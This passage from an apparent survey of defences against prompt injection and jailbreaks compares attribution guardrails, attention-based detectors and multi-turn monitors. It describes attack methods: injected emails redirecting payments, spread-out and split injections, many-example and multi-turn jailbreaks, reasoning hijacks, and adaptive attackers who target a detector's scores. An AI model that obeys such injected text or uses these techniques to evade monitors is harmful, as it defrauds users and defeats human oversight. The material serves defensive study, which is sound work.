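He et al. also tested AttriGuard against attackers who knew the defense and could make up to 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. The attackers succeeded in 4 cases on Gemini (6.6%) and 6 on Llama (9.8%), compared with 29.5% and 41.0% of cases against PromptArmor. Raising the limit to 500 attempts on Gemini produced no more successes against AttriGuard. These tests used the stricter rewriting, though, so the default setting may be easier to beat.

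All the successful attacks aimed to make the agent visit a particular website, which an agent doing research could treat as a sensible step in the user's task. He and colleagues argue that the attribution was correct in these cases, because the user's request did make the visit plausible. If so, a guardrail can attribute an action correctly and still let an attack through.

### Two payments that depend on one email

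A user tells an agent: "Pay Rosa's $200 invoice. Her account number is in her email." The agent reads the email and proposes a payment to Rosa's account. In a second version, the email also contains an injected order to send $200 to a stranger, and the agent proposes that payment instead. These are invented log-probabilities for the two calls, each 20 tokens long:

| | Payment to Rosa | Payment to the stranger |
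|---|---|---|
| Log-probability with the full context | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Without the user's request | −3.2 | −0.9 |
| Without the email | −18.6 | −18.8 |
| Influence of the request, per token | 0.15 | 0.025 |
| Influence of the email, per token | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Both payments depend equally on the email, because without it the agent has to guess the account number. The log-probability of guessing eight random digits is $-8\ln 10 \approx -18.4$. With $\tau = 0$, CausalArmor would flag the email in both cases. The false alarm might be harmless, since the cleaning should keep Rosa's account number, but cleaning would still take time and could remove something the agent needs.

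A lower threshold could separate these two payments, because the user's request supports the payment to Rosa more than the one to the stranger. The request's score minus the email's is −0.77 for Rosa and −0.895 for the stranger, so $\tau = -0.8$ would flag only the second. But if a fraudster writes the email in Rosa's name and gives a different account number, the request supports the fraudulent payment as much as it supported the real one, and the scores could be identical.

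AttriGuard should handle the original pair better. The rewritten email still contains Rosa's account number, so AttriGuard should allow that payment, while the order to pay the stranger should have much less influence on the agent. But AttriGuard would probably allow the payment to the fraudster, because a false account number looks like any other fact. He and colleagues exclude cases in which the user lets outside text fully determine the attacker's target, and they acknowledge that causal attribution cannot verify whether such text is authentic.

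Attention Tracker could have a similar problem, since an agent may have to attend to an email just to copy a number from it.

### Moving a value from the user to a tool

Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, tested this objection with 24 matched cases. In one version of each case, the user states a value that the action needs, such as an account number. In the other, a legitimate tool supplies it instead. The user's permission, the value and the final tool call are the same in both. They scored each call with a version of CausalArmor's measure, which subtracts the untrusted text's influence from the user's, so lower scores look more like an attack.

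Moving the value lowered the score in all 24 cases, by an average of 1.18 when Llama computed the probabilities and 1.01 when Gemma did. Ahad and colleagues then changed the call to an unauthorized one that used the same function, for example with a different recipient. This call scored lower than the authorized one by a further 0.53 on average with Llama and 0.46 with Gemma. So the score responds to attacks, but it responded more to a harmless change in where the value came from. The harmless change had the larger effect in 23 of the 24 cases with Llama but only 14 with Gemma.

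The direction of the first result is almost guaranteed, because a measure of influence has to follow the information that the call depends on. Its size probably depends on how easily the model could have guessed the value, so other values might reverse the comparison between the two changes. The effect on decisions matters more in practice:

| | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which moving the value turned "allow" into "flag" at τ = 0 | 20 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
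| Authorized calls flagged at τ = 0 | 62.5% | 72.9% |
| Matched unauthorized calls flagged at τ = 0 | 75.0% | 91.7% |
| Unauthorized calls flagged at a threshold with no false alarms | 25.0% | 37.5% |

No threshold separated the two kinds of call well. Ahad and colleagues constructed the cases to expose the problem, so these false-alarm rates do not predict the rates in a deployed system. The guardrail also activated on 18 of the 26 privileged decisions they examined in benign runs. Each activation added an average of about 2.4 seconds of cleaning, but they did not show that this made the tasks fail.

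In another set of 29 benign decisions from benchmark tasks, the user's request had the most influence in 75.0% of cases where the user had supplied the necessary value, compared with 16.7% where the agent had to look it up. A benchmark whose requests include every detail would therefore make such a guardrail look better than it is.

Ahad and colleagues had no released code for CausalArmor, so they rebuilt the method from its paper. Their version had an ASR of 3.4% on one set of attacks, whereas Kim and colleagues reported at most 0.6% with the same agent model. The original may separate some cases better, but it would still compare the same two influences.

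### Authorized calls that AttriGuard blocked

Ahad and colleagues also ran AttriGuard 240 times on authorized calls and 240 times on their unauthorized counterparts. It blocked 47.1% of the authorized calls and 36.3% of the unauthorized ones. The 95% confidence interval for the unauthorized rate minus the authorized rate runs from −36.3 to 14.6 percentage points. The test therefore does not show that AttriGuard blocks authorized calls more often than unauthorized ones, but it also gives no sign that AttriGuard blocks them less often.

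Of the calls that reached the LLM judge, it blocked 85.1% of the unauthorized ones and 66.3% of the authorized ones. But 138 of the 240 unauthorized calls never reached the judge, because the second run produced exactly the same call and AttriGuard allowed it automatically. Only 70 authorized calls passed this way. Ahad and colleagues could not establish why the second run reproduced so many unauthorized calls. Rewriting an injected order as a statement may still have left the agent enough reason to follow it.

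An agent can still complete a task after a guardrail blocks one of its calls, so Ahad and colleagues also ran 14 complete tasks, five times each under each condition. When outside text conflicted with the user's instructions, AttriGuard reduced the chosen unauthorized outcome from 17 of 70 runs to 2. The authorized outcome occurred in 47 runs with the guardrail and 38 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Ahad and colleagues had predicted that the guardrail would reduce authorized outcomes more when the outside text conflicted with the user's instructions than when it agreed with them, but they found the opposite.

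The agent recovered less often from false alarms than from correct blocks. It completed the user's task in 12 of 13 runs after AttriGuard blocked an unauthorized call, but in none of the 9 runs after it blocked an authorized one. In runs without injected text, task success fell from 46 of 70 to 39. This is a larger loss than He and colleagues found overall, although 14 tasks are too few to estimate it well.

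The complete runs also exposed a fault in the tested version of AttriGuard. When it blocked a tool call, it could let the agent's next calls run without the usual check. This happened to 18 of 168 privileged calls, and two of those had the unauthorized effect. A small patch restored the check, so the problem is with the software rather than with attribution.

Having an LLM interpret the influential text does not necessarily solve the problem either. AgentWatcher finds the text that influenced an action and has an LLM apply security rules to it. When the outside text agreed with the user, AgentWatcher flagged 4 of 24 authorized calls and 21 of 24 unauthorized ones. When the text conflicted with the user, it flagged all 48 calls, including those where the agent had correctly ignored the text.

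CausalArmor can show which tool result supported a call more than the user's request did, and AttriGuard can show whether the agent still makes the call when outside text is less able to instruct it. Both results help in investigating a suspicious call, but neither guardrail has a record of what the user permitted beyond the request itself, so a separate check has to establish permission.

### Checking permission as well as influence

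*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) separates the text that induces a tool call from the authority to execute it. A guardrail cannot simply keep all outside information out of tool calls, because many legitimate arguments, like Rosa's account number, become available only while the agent is working. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that the agent use a sensitive argument only if the user's intent authorizes its value and the value comes from a source allowed for that argument's role. For instance, a company directory, but not an incoming email, might be allowed to supply an account number.

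Some systems combine permission checks with tracing. *ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduces 40 tasks that an agent can complete only with details from outside text, such as "pay my latest electricity bill". Its guardrail labels parts of that text as sound or suspicious evidence, and allows an action only if the sound parts support the action's arguments and the action stays within limits drawn from the user's request.

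ARGUS reduced the ASR from 28.8% to 3.8% and blocked something in 7.5% of the tasks without an attack. MELON, which reruns the agent with the user's task hidden and looks for calls that still appear, had a lower ASR, 1.6%, but blocked something in 35% of the clean tasks. Most of ARGUS's protection comes from labeling the text, since its ASR was 25.0% without that step. ARGUS therefore depends heavily on an LLM recognizing suspicious text, a dependence that attribution was supposed to reduce.

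Permission checks raise false alarms too. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tests a gate with a strict list of allowed actions on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The gate blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, and success on clean tasks fell from 100% to 80%. Both agents already resisted all 20 attacks without a defense, so the gate had no measurable benefit in this test.

Sometimes an agent is supposed to base its actions on outside text. *Standing, Not Truth* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) studies coding agents that choose between software packages by reading the publishers' descriptions. In the attack, one publisher falsely states that a competitor's package is no longer maintained. The description contains no instruction, and the user did ask the agent to choose a package. A check for influence flagged all 144 attacked decisions and all 60 honest ones, because the descriptions are meant to influence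 the choice.

Louck and colleagues instead check whether a publisher is entitled to make a claim about a package. Removing claims about other publishers' packages stopped 130 of 131 otherwise successful attacks and changed none of 348 honest choices. The check does not require verifying that a claim is true, but it cannot catch a publisher who lies about its own package.

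## Long inputs, spread-out attacks and adaptive attackers

An attribution method that works on short benchmark prompts may fail when the input is long, when the attack is spread across the prompt, or when the attacker knows how the defense computes its scores. A single attack can combine these three problems, but each has a different cause and needs a different remedy.

### How long tool outputs dilute attention

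Attention Tracker's focus score compares a head's attention to the trusted instruction with its attention to the data, so it depends on how much data there is. A head gives each token a positive raw weight, then divides each weight by the total. If the instruction's tokens have a combined raw weight of 300 and those of a short, harmless email have 100, the focus score is 300/400 = 0.75. A harmless tool output twenty times as long might have a combined raw weight of 2,000, which would lower the score to 300/2,300 = 0.13. A threshold chosen for short emails would flag this output as an attack.

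A lower threshold would not help much. If an injection adds 200 to the data's raw weight, the short email's score drops from 0.75 to 0.50, but the long output's score drops only from 0.13 to 0.12. Ordinary differences in length between tool outputs could easily hide such a small change.

Kawasaki and Lee found this kind of overlap in Llama 3 8B. On deepset's short prompts, benign inputs had clearly higher focus scores than attacks, but on AgentDojo's much longer inputs, the two groups' scores largely coincided. The average AUROC across models was 0.97 on deepset and 0.57 on AgentDojo, where it ranged from 0.39 for Qwen2 to 0.83 for Gemma 2.

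They also developed a replacement, AttnDA, which uses every head and gives each one its own weight:

$$w_h = \frac{\mu_{\text{attacked}} - \mu_{\text{normal}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{normal}} + \sigma^2_{\text{attacked}}}.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the head's focus score in the training data. The full formula includes a small correction that keeps the weights stable. AttnDA multiplies each head's focus score by its weight and adds the results. A higher total indicates an attack.

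The table gives the average AUROC on AgentDojo for different training data. The last column gives the results for a classifier that reads the model's internal state at the final input token.

| Training data | Attention Tracker | AttnDA | Internal-state classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic sentences from GPT-4 | 0.57 | 0.62 | Not reported |
| deepset | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| InjecAgent (tool outputs) | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
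| LLMail-Inject (emails) | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| AgentDojo | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

Retraining Attention Tracker on AgentDojo raised its AUROC only to 0.62, while AttnDA reached 0.94 with the same training data. The attention heads therefore contain information about these injections, but Attention Tracker discards much of it. On AgentDojo, 41.7% of the heads in Qwen2-1.5B focused more, rather than less, on the user's instruction under attack, and Attention Tracker's selection rule excludes all such heads. On deepset and LLMail-Inject, such heads had almost no weight in AttnDA.

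AttnDA works well on AgentDojo only when its training data includes examples from AgentDojo. With any other training data, its AUROC there was at most 0.65. But when trained on AgentDojo, it reached 0.81 to 0.86 on the other three datasets. A more flexible version, which also modeled correlations between heads in the same layer, reached 0.98 on AgentDojo with Qwen2 but only 0.26 to 0.57 elsewhere, a clear sign of overfitting.

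The AgentDojo results come from just 51 samples, which Kawasaki and Lee split between training and testing. AttnDA's 0.94 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.84 to 1.00, which does not account for the uncertainty from the small training set. When they resampled that set, about a quarter of the heads did not keep a consistent direction, so the 41.7% figure is also rough.

Kawasaki and Lee kept their sample small, using only AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks, because the memory needed to store the table of attention weights grows with the square of the input's length. The table added 7.9 gigabytes at 2,048 tokens and would add about 126 gigabytes at 8,192. The internal-state classifier needed only 2.2 gigabytes in total at 2,048 tokens.

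### Finding a few responsible passages

An investigator with a suspicious answer and a long document needs to know which passages produced the answer. Leave-one-out becomes slow on long documents, and it gives a low score to an injection that appears more than once.

*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) finds the most influential passages by elimination. To find the top five of 200 passages, it divides them into eight groups of 25 and scores each group as a unit, for example with Shapley values. It keeps the five highest-scoring groups, splits each in half, scores the ten halves and again keeps the top five, repeating until each group is a single passage. The number of model runs grows with the logarithm of the number of passages.

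Wang and colleagues prove that this search succeeds in two idealized cases: when the output appears only if all the responsible passages are present, and when any one of them is enough to produce it. The proof assumes the investigator asks for at least as many passages as are responsible.

Attention-based surrogates avoid most of the model runs. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, introduce AT2, which learns in advance how far each attention head predicts the effect of deleting text. A passage $s$ then gets the score

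$$\tau(s) = \sum_{l,h} \theta_{l,h}\, A_{l,h}(s),$$

where $A_{l,h}(s)$ is the attention from the answer to the passage in head $h$ of layer $l$, and $\theta_{l,h}$ is the learned weight of that head. Training takes about 64,000 model runs with random deletions. After that, scoring a new answer takes less than half the time of a single forward pass. On question answering and reasoning tasks, AT2 did about as well as methods that make many deletions for every example. Cohen-Wang and colleagues did not test it on attacks.

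Redundancy is also a problem for attention, as *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) shows. When several passages push the model toward the same answer, they split its attention. If a head scores five tokens equally, each gets at most a fifth of its attention.

AttnTrace therefore scores 30 random subsets of the document, each with 40% of the passages, and averages the results. If an injection appears five times, each copy shares attention with an average of 1.6 others in a subset instead of 4. Within a passage, AttnTrace counts only the five tokens that receive the most attention, because the weights on the other tokens are mostly noise.

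The table compares these methods on Llama 3.1 8B. For the injection test, the researchers inserted the same instruction at five random points in each document, and the documents averaged about 11,000 words. For the false-information test, they planted five false passages in a database, and the model retrieved 50 passages from it. Each method selected five passages, and precision is the share of these that were malicious.

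| Method | Precision, injections | Time, injections | Precision, false passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.06 | 9 s | 0.33 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192 s | 0.27 |
| Each passage on its own | 0.94 | 4 s | 0.77 |
| Average attention | 0.77 | 2 s | 0.75 |
| AT2 | 0.87 | 3 s | 0.66 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 404 s | 0.80 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 22 s | 0.95 |

A simpler method gives the model one passage at a time and checks how likely the answer becomes. It was as precise as TracLLM on the injections and took about a hundredth of the time, because every copy of the injection was enough on its own to produce the answer. The more elaborate methods are more useful when passages work only in combination. In a test with pairs of such passages, AttnTrace and TracLLM both found 98% of the injected instructions, while AttnTrace found 99% of the false information and TracLLM found 91%.

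On the false passages, AT2 did worse than a plain average of the attention weights. The attention heads that matter for ordinary questions may differ from those that matter in an attack, so anyone using AT2 for security should probably train it on attacks as well.

A tracing method can also work without access to the attacked model. Wang and colleagues ran AttnTrace on Llama 3.1 8B to trace GPT-5's answers back to passages in documents that contained three copies of an injection. Removing the five passages that AttnTrace identified cut the attack success rate (ASR) on GPT-5 from 60% to zero. In a single case study, an 18,350-word scientific paper contained a hidden instruction to write a favorable review, and AttnTrace found it in 36 seconds.

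### Tracing before detecting

Tracing can also shorten the input for a detector. Wang and colleagues ran Attention Tracker on only the three passages that AttnTrace considered most influential. For plain injected instructions, the AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.95, and the detector missed 21% of attacks instead of 64%. False alarms fell from 13% to 6%. The procedure needs the model's answer and takes 10 to 20 seconds, so it suits an investigation better than a live guardrail.

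This experiment also suggests that length alone does not explain the poor results on AgentDojo. Even without tracing, Attention Tracker had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on four of the six kinds of injection, in documents of about 11,000 words. The conditions favored detection, since each injection appeared three times and the test counted only successful attacks. Still, the structure of AgentDojo's tool outputs may matter as much as their size.

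### Scores for single tokens in long prompts

Scores for individual tokens are less reliable than scores for passages. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (NeurIPS 2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues hid a sentence with a made-up password in irrelevant text and asked the model for the password. Only that sentence, the question and the system prompt should matter, so any score a method gives the remaining text is an error.

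Their own method, Attention Bias Optimization (ABO), adds an adjustable number $\alpha_i$ to the attention score of each token $i$, in every head and before normalization. It then searches for the numbers that minimize

$$-\log p(y \mid x, \alpha) + \lambda \sum_i \sigma(\alpha_i),$$

where $y$ is the answer and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The first term rewards extra attention that makes the answer more likely, while the second penalizes extra attention in general. The resulting $\alpha_i$ is the token's attribution.

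For Mistral 7B, the table shows the share of the total score that each method gave to the relevant text. The number in brackets shows how this share compares with that of a method that scores every token equally.

| Method | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 7.2% (1.0×) | 0.7% (1.0×) |
| Gradient norm | 10.2% (1.4×) | 1.2% (1.6×) |
| AT2 | 20.4% (2.8×) | 5.6% (7.8×) |
| ABO | 45.3% (6.3×) | 15.4% (21.4×) |

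Zhang and colleagues conclude that the older methods collapse on long inputs. This is fair for the gradient norm, which is hardly better than equal scores at either 1,000 or 10,000 tokens. For AT2 and ABO, the percentages fall partly because the test adds irrelevant text while the amount of relevant text stays the same. Compared with equal scores, their scores are more concentrated on the relevant text at 10,000 tokens than at 1,000.

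An investigator who reads only the highest-scoring tokens could still be misled. In the heat maps for the older methods, the errors were concentrated on punctuation and common words such as "the" and "of". A few of these tokens could outrank the words that mattered.

Another limitation of ABO is that it finds tokens that would make the answer more likely if the model attended to them more, and these are not necessarily the tokens that produced the answer. Zhang and colleagues add that its results vary between runs and that the search takes a lot of computation. Their test only requires the model to copy a fact from the text, so it does not show how well ABO would explain a jailbreak.

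### When no small part carries the attack

Even perfectly accurate attribution scores for every passage may explain little about a many-example jailbreak. Suppose the log-odds of compliance rise with the natural logarithm of the number of examples. Going from 1 example to 100 adds $\ln 100 = 4.6$, but deleting one of the 100 subtracts only $\ln(100/99) = 0.01$. The 100 leave-one-out scores total 1.0, less than a quarter of the effect. A method that names the five most influential passages would pick five examples almost arbitrarily.

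The number of examples is the useful explanation for why many-example prompts succeed, and an investigator could establish this by deleting examples in larger and larger batches. Attention studies provide little evidence so far. Hu and colleagues included many-example prompts in their work on attention slipping, but each prompt had only eight examples.

An attacker can also split one instruction into pieces. When Wang and colleagues scattered four pieces through a long document, the five passages AttnTrace chose included 77–87% of the pieces, depending on the dataset. Choosing ten passages raised this to 88–98%, but more than half of those passages were harmless. Tracing methods that score each passage independently did poorly, because no piece had much effect by itself.

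Fluent jailbreaks are harder to divide into parts. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) audited six defenses on six open models with 100 fluent jailbreaks, most of them from public sources. Without a defense, the average ASR was 13.33%. Granite 4.1 answered 56 of the prompts, Phi-4 answered 24, and the other four models refused all of them.

One of the defenses, Erase-and-Check, deletes text from the end of the prompt and runs a safety filter on each shortened version. If the prompt ends with an optimized suffix, one of the shortened versions should contain only the harmful request, which the filter can recognize. Against the fluent jailbreaks, the attack success rate was 13.16% whether the defense could delete up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt.

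The defense erased only trailing text, so the test cannot support Pratap and colleagues' inference that no continuous region carries the attack. A role-play frame at the start of the prompt would remain after every deletion, and so would a few critical words scattered through the first half. The audit also defines a semantic jailbreak as one that has no compact part whose removal would stop it, which assumes what the test was supposed to determine. Deleting single spans and combinations of spans from the same prompts would be a better test.

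The records for this defense are also hard to interpret. Pratap and colleagues count 91 of them as missed jailbreaks, even though every shortened version in those records is labeled unsafe. The original defense blocks a prompt if the filter flags even one version.

SmoothLLM, another defense in the audit, may have made Phi-4 less safe. The model answered 38 of the prompts with SmoothLLM and 24 without it. Pratap and colleagues suggest that SmoothLLM's random character changes leave the meaning of a role-play intact but disturb the wording the model has learned to refuse. The increase has a $p$-value of about 0.03, but this is weak evidence because the increase was the largest of 30 comparisons.

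### Attacks spread over several turns

Multi-turn attacks succeeded far more often in the same audit, in 42.1% of 6,000 four-turn conversations. Single-turn results did not predict multi-turn results well. DeepSeek-R1 refused every single-turn jailbreak but failed in 75.7% of its multi-turn conversations, while OLMo 3.1 failed in 5.0%.

A monitor watched these conversations. It gives each turn $i$ a score $\ell_i$, which is positive if the turn looks more like part of an attack than part of a normal conversation, and keeps a running total that cannot fall below zero:

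$$G_i = \max(0,\, G_{i-1} + \ell_i).$$

The rule raises an alarm when $G_i$ reaches a threshold. If four polite turns score −0.2, 0.1, −0.1 and 0.3, the total goes from 0 to 0.1, back to 0 and then to 0.3, so a threshold of 1 is not reached. The rule is guaranteed to detect an attack quickly only if the scores are positive on average once the attack has begun.

The monitor flagged 12.1% of the successful attacks and 15.1% of the conversations in which no jailbreak occurred, so its alarms were no better than random. Each turn seems to have looked harmless on its own, and adding up the turns' scores cannot reveal an intent that depends on how the turns fit together.

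This result may reflect the scores more than monitoring in general. Pratap and colleagues added this stopping rule to the original monitor, which had a reported success rate of 93% on its own benchmark without it. They also combined results from a keyword scorer and an LLM scorer, each of which scored individual turns. The keyword scorer would probably miss polite paraphrases, and separate results would show whether the LLM did better.

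### Long reasoning before the answer

Reasoning models write a long text between the prompt and the answer. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) examines how this text affects refusal in four open models. Fixing the reasoning text made it much easier to predict whether a model would refuse. In distilled models, which learn from another model's outputs, small differences in the opening sentence of the reasoning could determine whether the model refused. Erasing a refusal direction still increased harmful answers, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models and with some damage to general abilities.

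An attribution therefore has to account for two steps. For a prompt $x$ and the possible reasoning texts $r$,

$$P(\text{comply} \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, P(\text{comply} \mid x, r).$$

If an investigator deletes a span of the prompt but keeps the recorded reasoning, the score includes only the span's direct effect on the answer. A role-play frame that worked by changing the reasoning could score close to zero. To include that effect, the investigator would have to generate new reasoning after the deletion, preferably several times. The investigator could also measure separately which sentences of the reasoning influenced the answer. AT2 can score those sentences, although Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this only on ordinary questions.

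*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) reports on jailbreaks that combine a harmful request with a harmless puzzle. The last response token's attention to the harmful request, relative to its attention to the puzzle, fell as the harmless reasoning grew from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens.

The ratio must have fallen because the model shifted its attention away from the request relative to the puzzle. If the extra reasoning had diluted attention to the whole prompt equally, both parts of the ratio would have shrunk by the same factor and the ratio would have stayed the same. But the measurement is correlational and uses attention weights, so it does not show that restoring attention to the request would restore refusal.

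*When Thinking Backfires* (2025) provides some causal evidence about attention in reasoning models. When reasoning is switched off, the template contains an empty space where the reasoning would be, and certain heads attend strongly to that space if the request is harmful. Removing these heads weakened the refusal signal more than removing random heads did. This resembles the role of the chat-template tokens in ordinary models, but because the reasoning space was empty, the result cannot show what happens after thousands of tokens of reasoning.

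### Why a published score becomes a target

A detector's results on a fixed collection of attacks describe its average performance, but an attacker needs only one attack that works. If a detector catches 95% of successful attacks and its misses are independent, an attacker with 60 different successful attacks has a 95% chance of getting at least one through, since $1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 0.95$. Real attacks resemble each other, so the true chance may be lower, but an attacker who knows the detector's score can also search for attacks it is especially likely to miss.

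The more a score differs from the attack's real influence, the more room an attacker has to manipulate the score without making the attack less effective. For example, attention weights can be small for text that contributes a lot, and a model can be confident in its first token for reasons unrelated to safety. A score based on deleting the text should leave less room, because text that has no effect when deleted contributes little to the attack, unless other text can replace it. The proof for TracLLM supports a similar argument, but only in its idealized cases.

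Results of adaptive evaluations range from no measurable loss for AttnTrace to detection no better than chance for Free Jailbreak Detection. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) reports breaking a defense based on a model's internal representations and proposes a rebuilt version.

Many of the defenses have not faced an equally demanding test:

| Method | Attacks in the evaluation |
|---|---|
| Free Jailbreak Detection | Aimed at both the model and the detector |
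| BASIS | Aimed at the probe that predicts successful injections |
| AttriGuard | Repeated attempts by attackers who knew the defense |
| AttnTrace | Aimed at its attention scores |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | Repeated attempts by paid testers |
| Steering with SAE features | Mostly fixed attacks, plus PAIR, which reacts to the defended model's answers |
| CausalArmor | Fixed injections, plus an attacker that reacts to the conversation |
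| Hijacking suppression, attention sharpening | Prompts prepared against undefended models |
| Layer skipping | Jailbreaks from a public collection |
| AttnDA | Fixed benchmarks |

The adaptive tests also vary in strength. AttnTrace's designers attacked their own method and failed to defeat it, but a better attack could still succeed. AttnDA's benchmarks include LLMail-Inject, whose attacks came from a competition in which people adapted to the defenses of a simulated email assistant but were not trying to evade AttnDA. In the audit by Pratap and colleagues, the attackers did not know which defense was in place, so the failures it found did not require adaptation.

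Attackers might try to write prompts that mislead both the model and the explanation. Researchers tested AT2 and ABO on ordinary tasks and LOCA on existing jailbreaks, so their results do not show whether this is possible. An investigator who suspects it can delete the text that the explanation identifies as the cause and generate a new answer. If the attack still works, the explanation missed something, whether by accident or because the attacker planned it.
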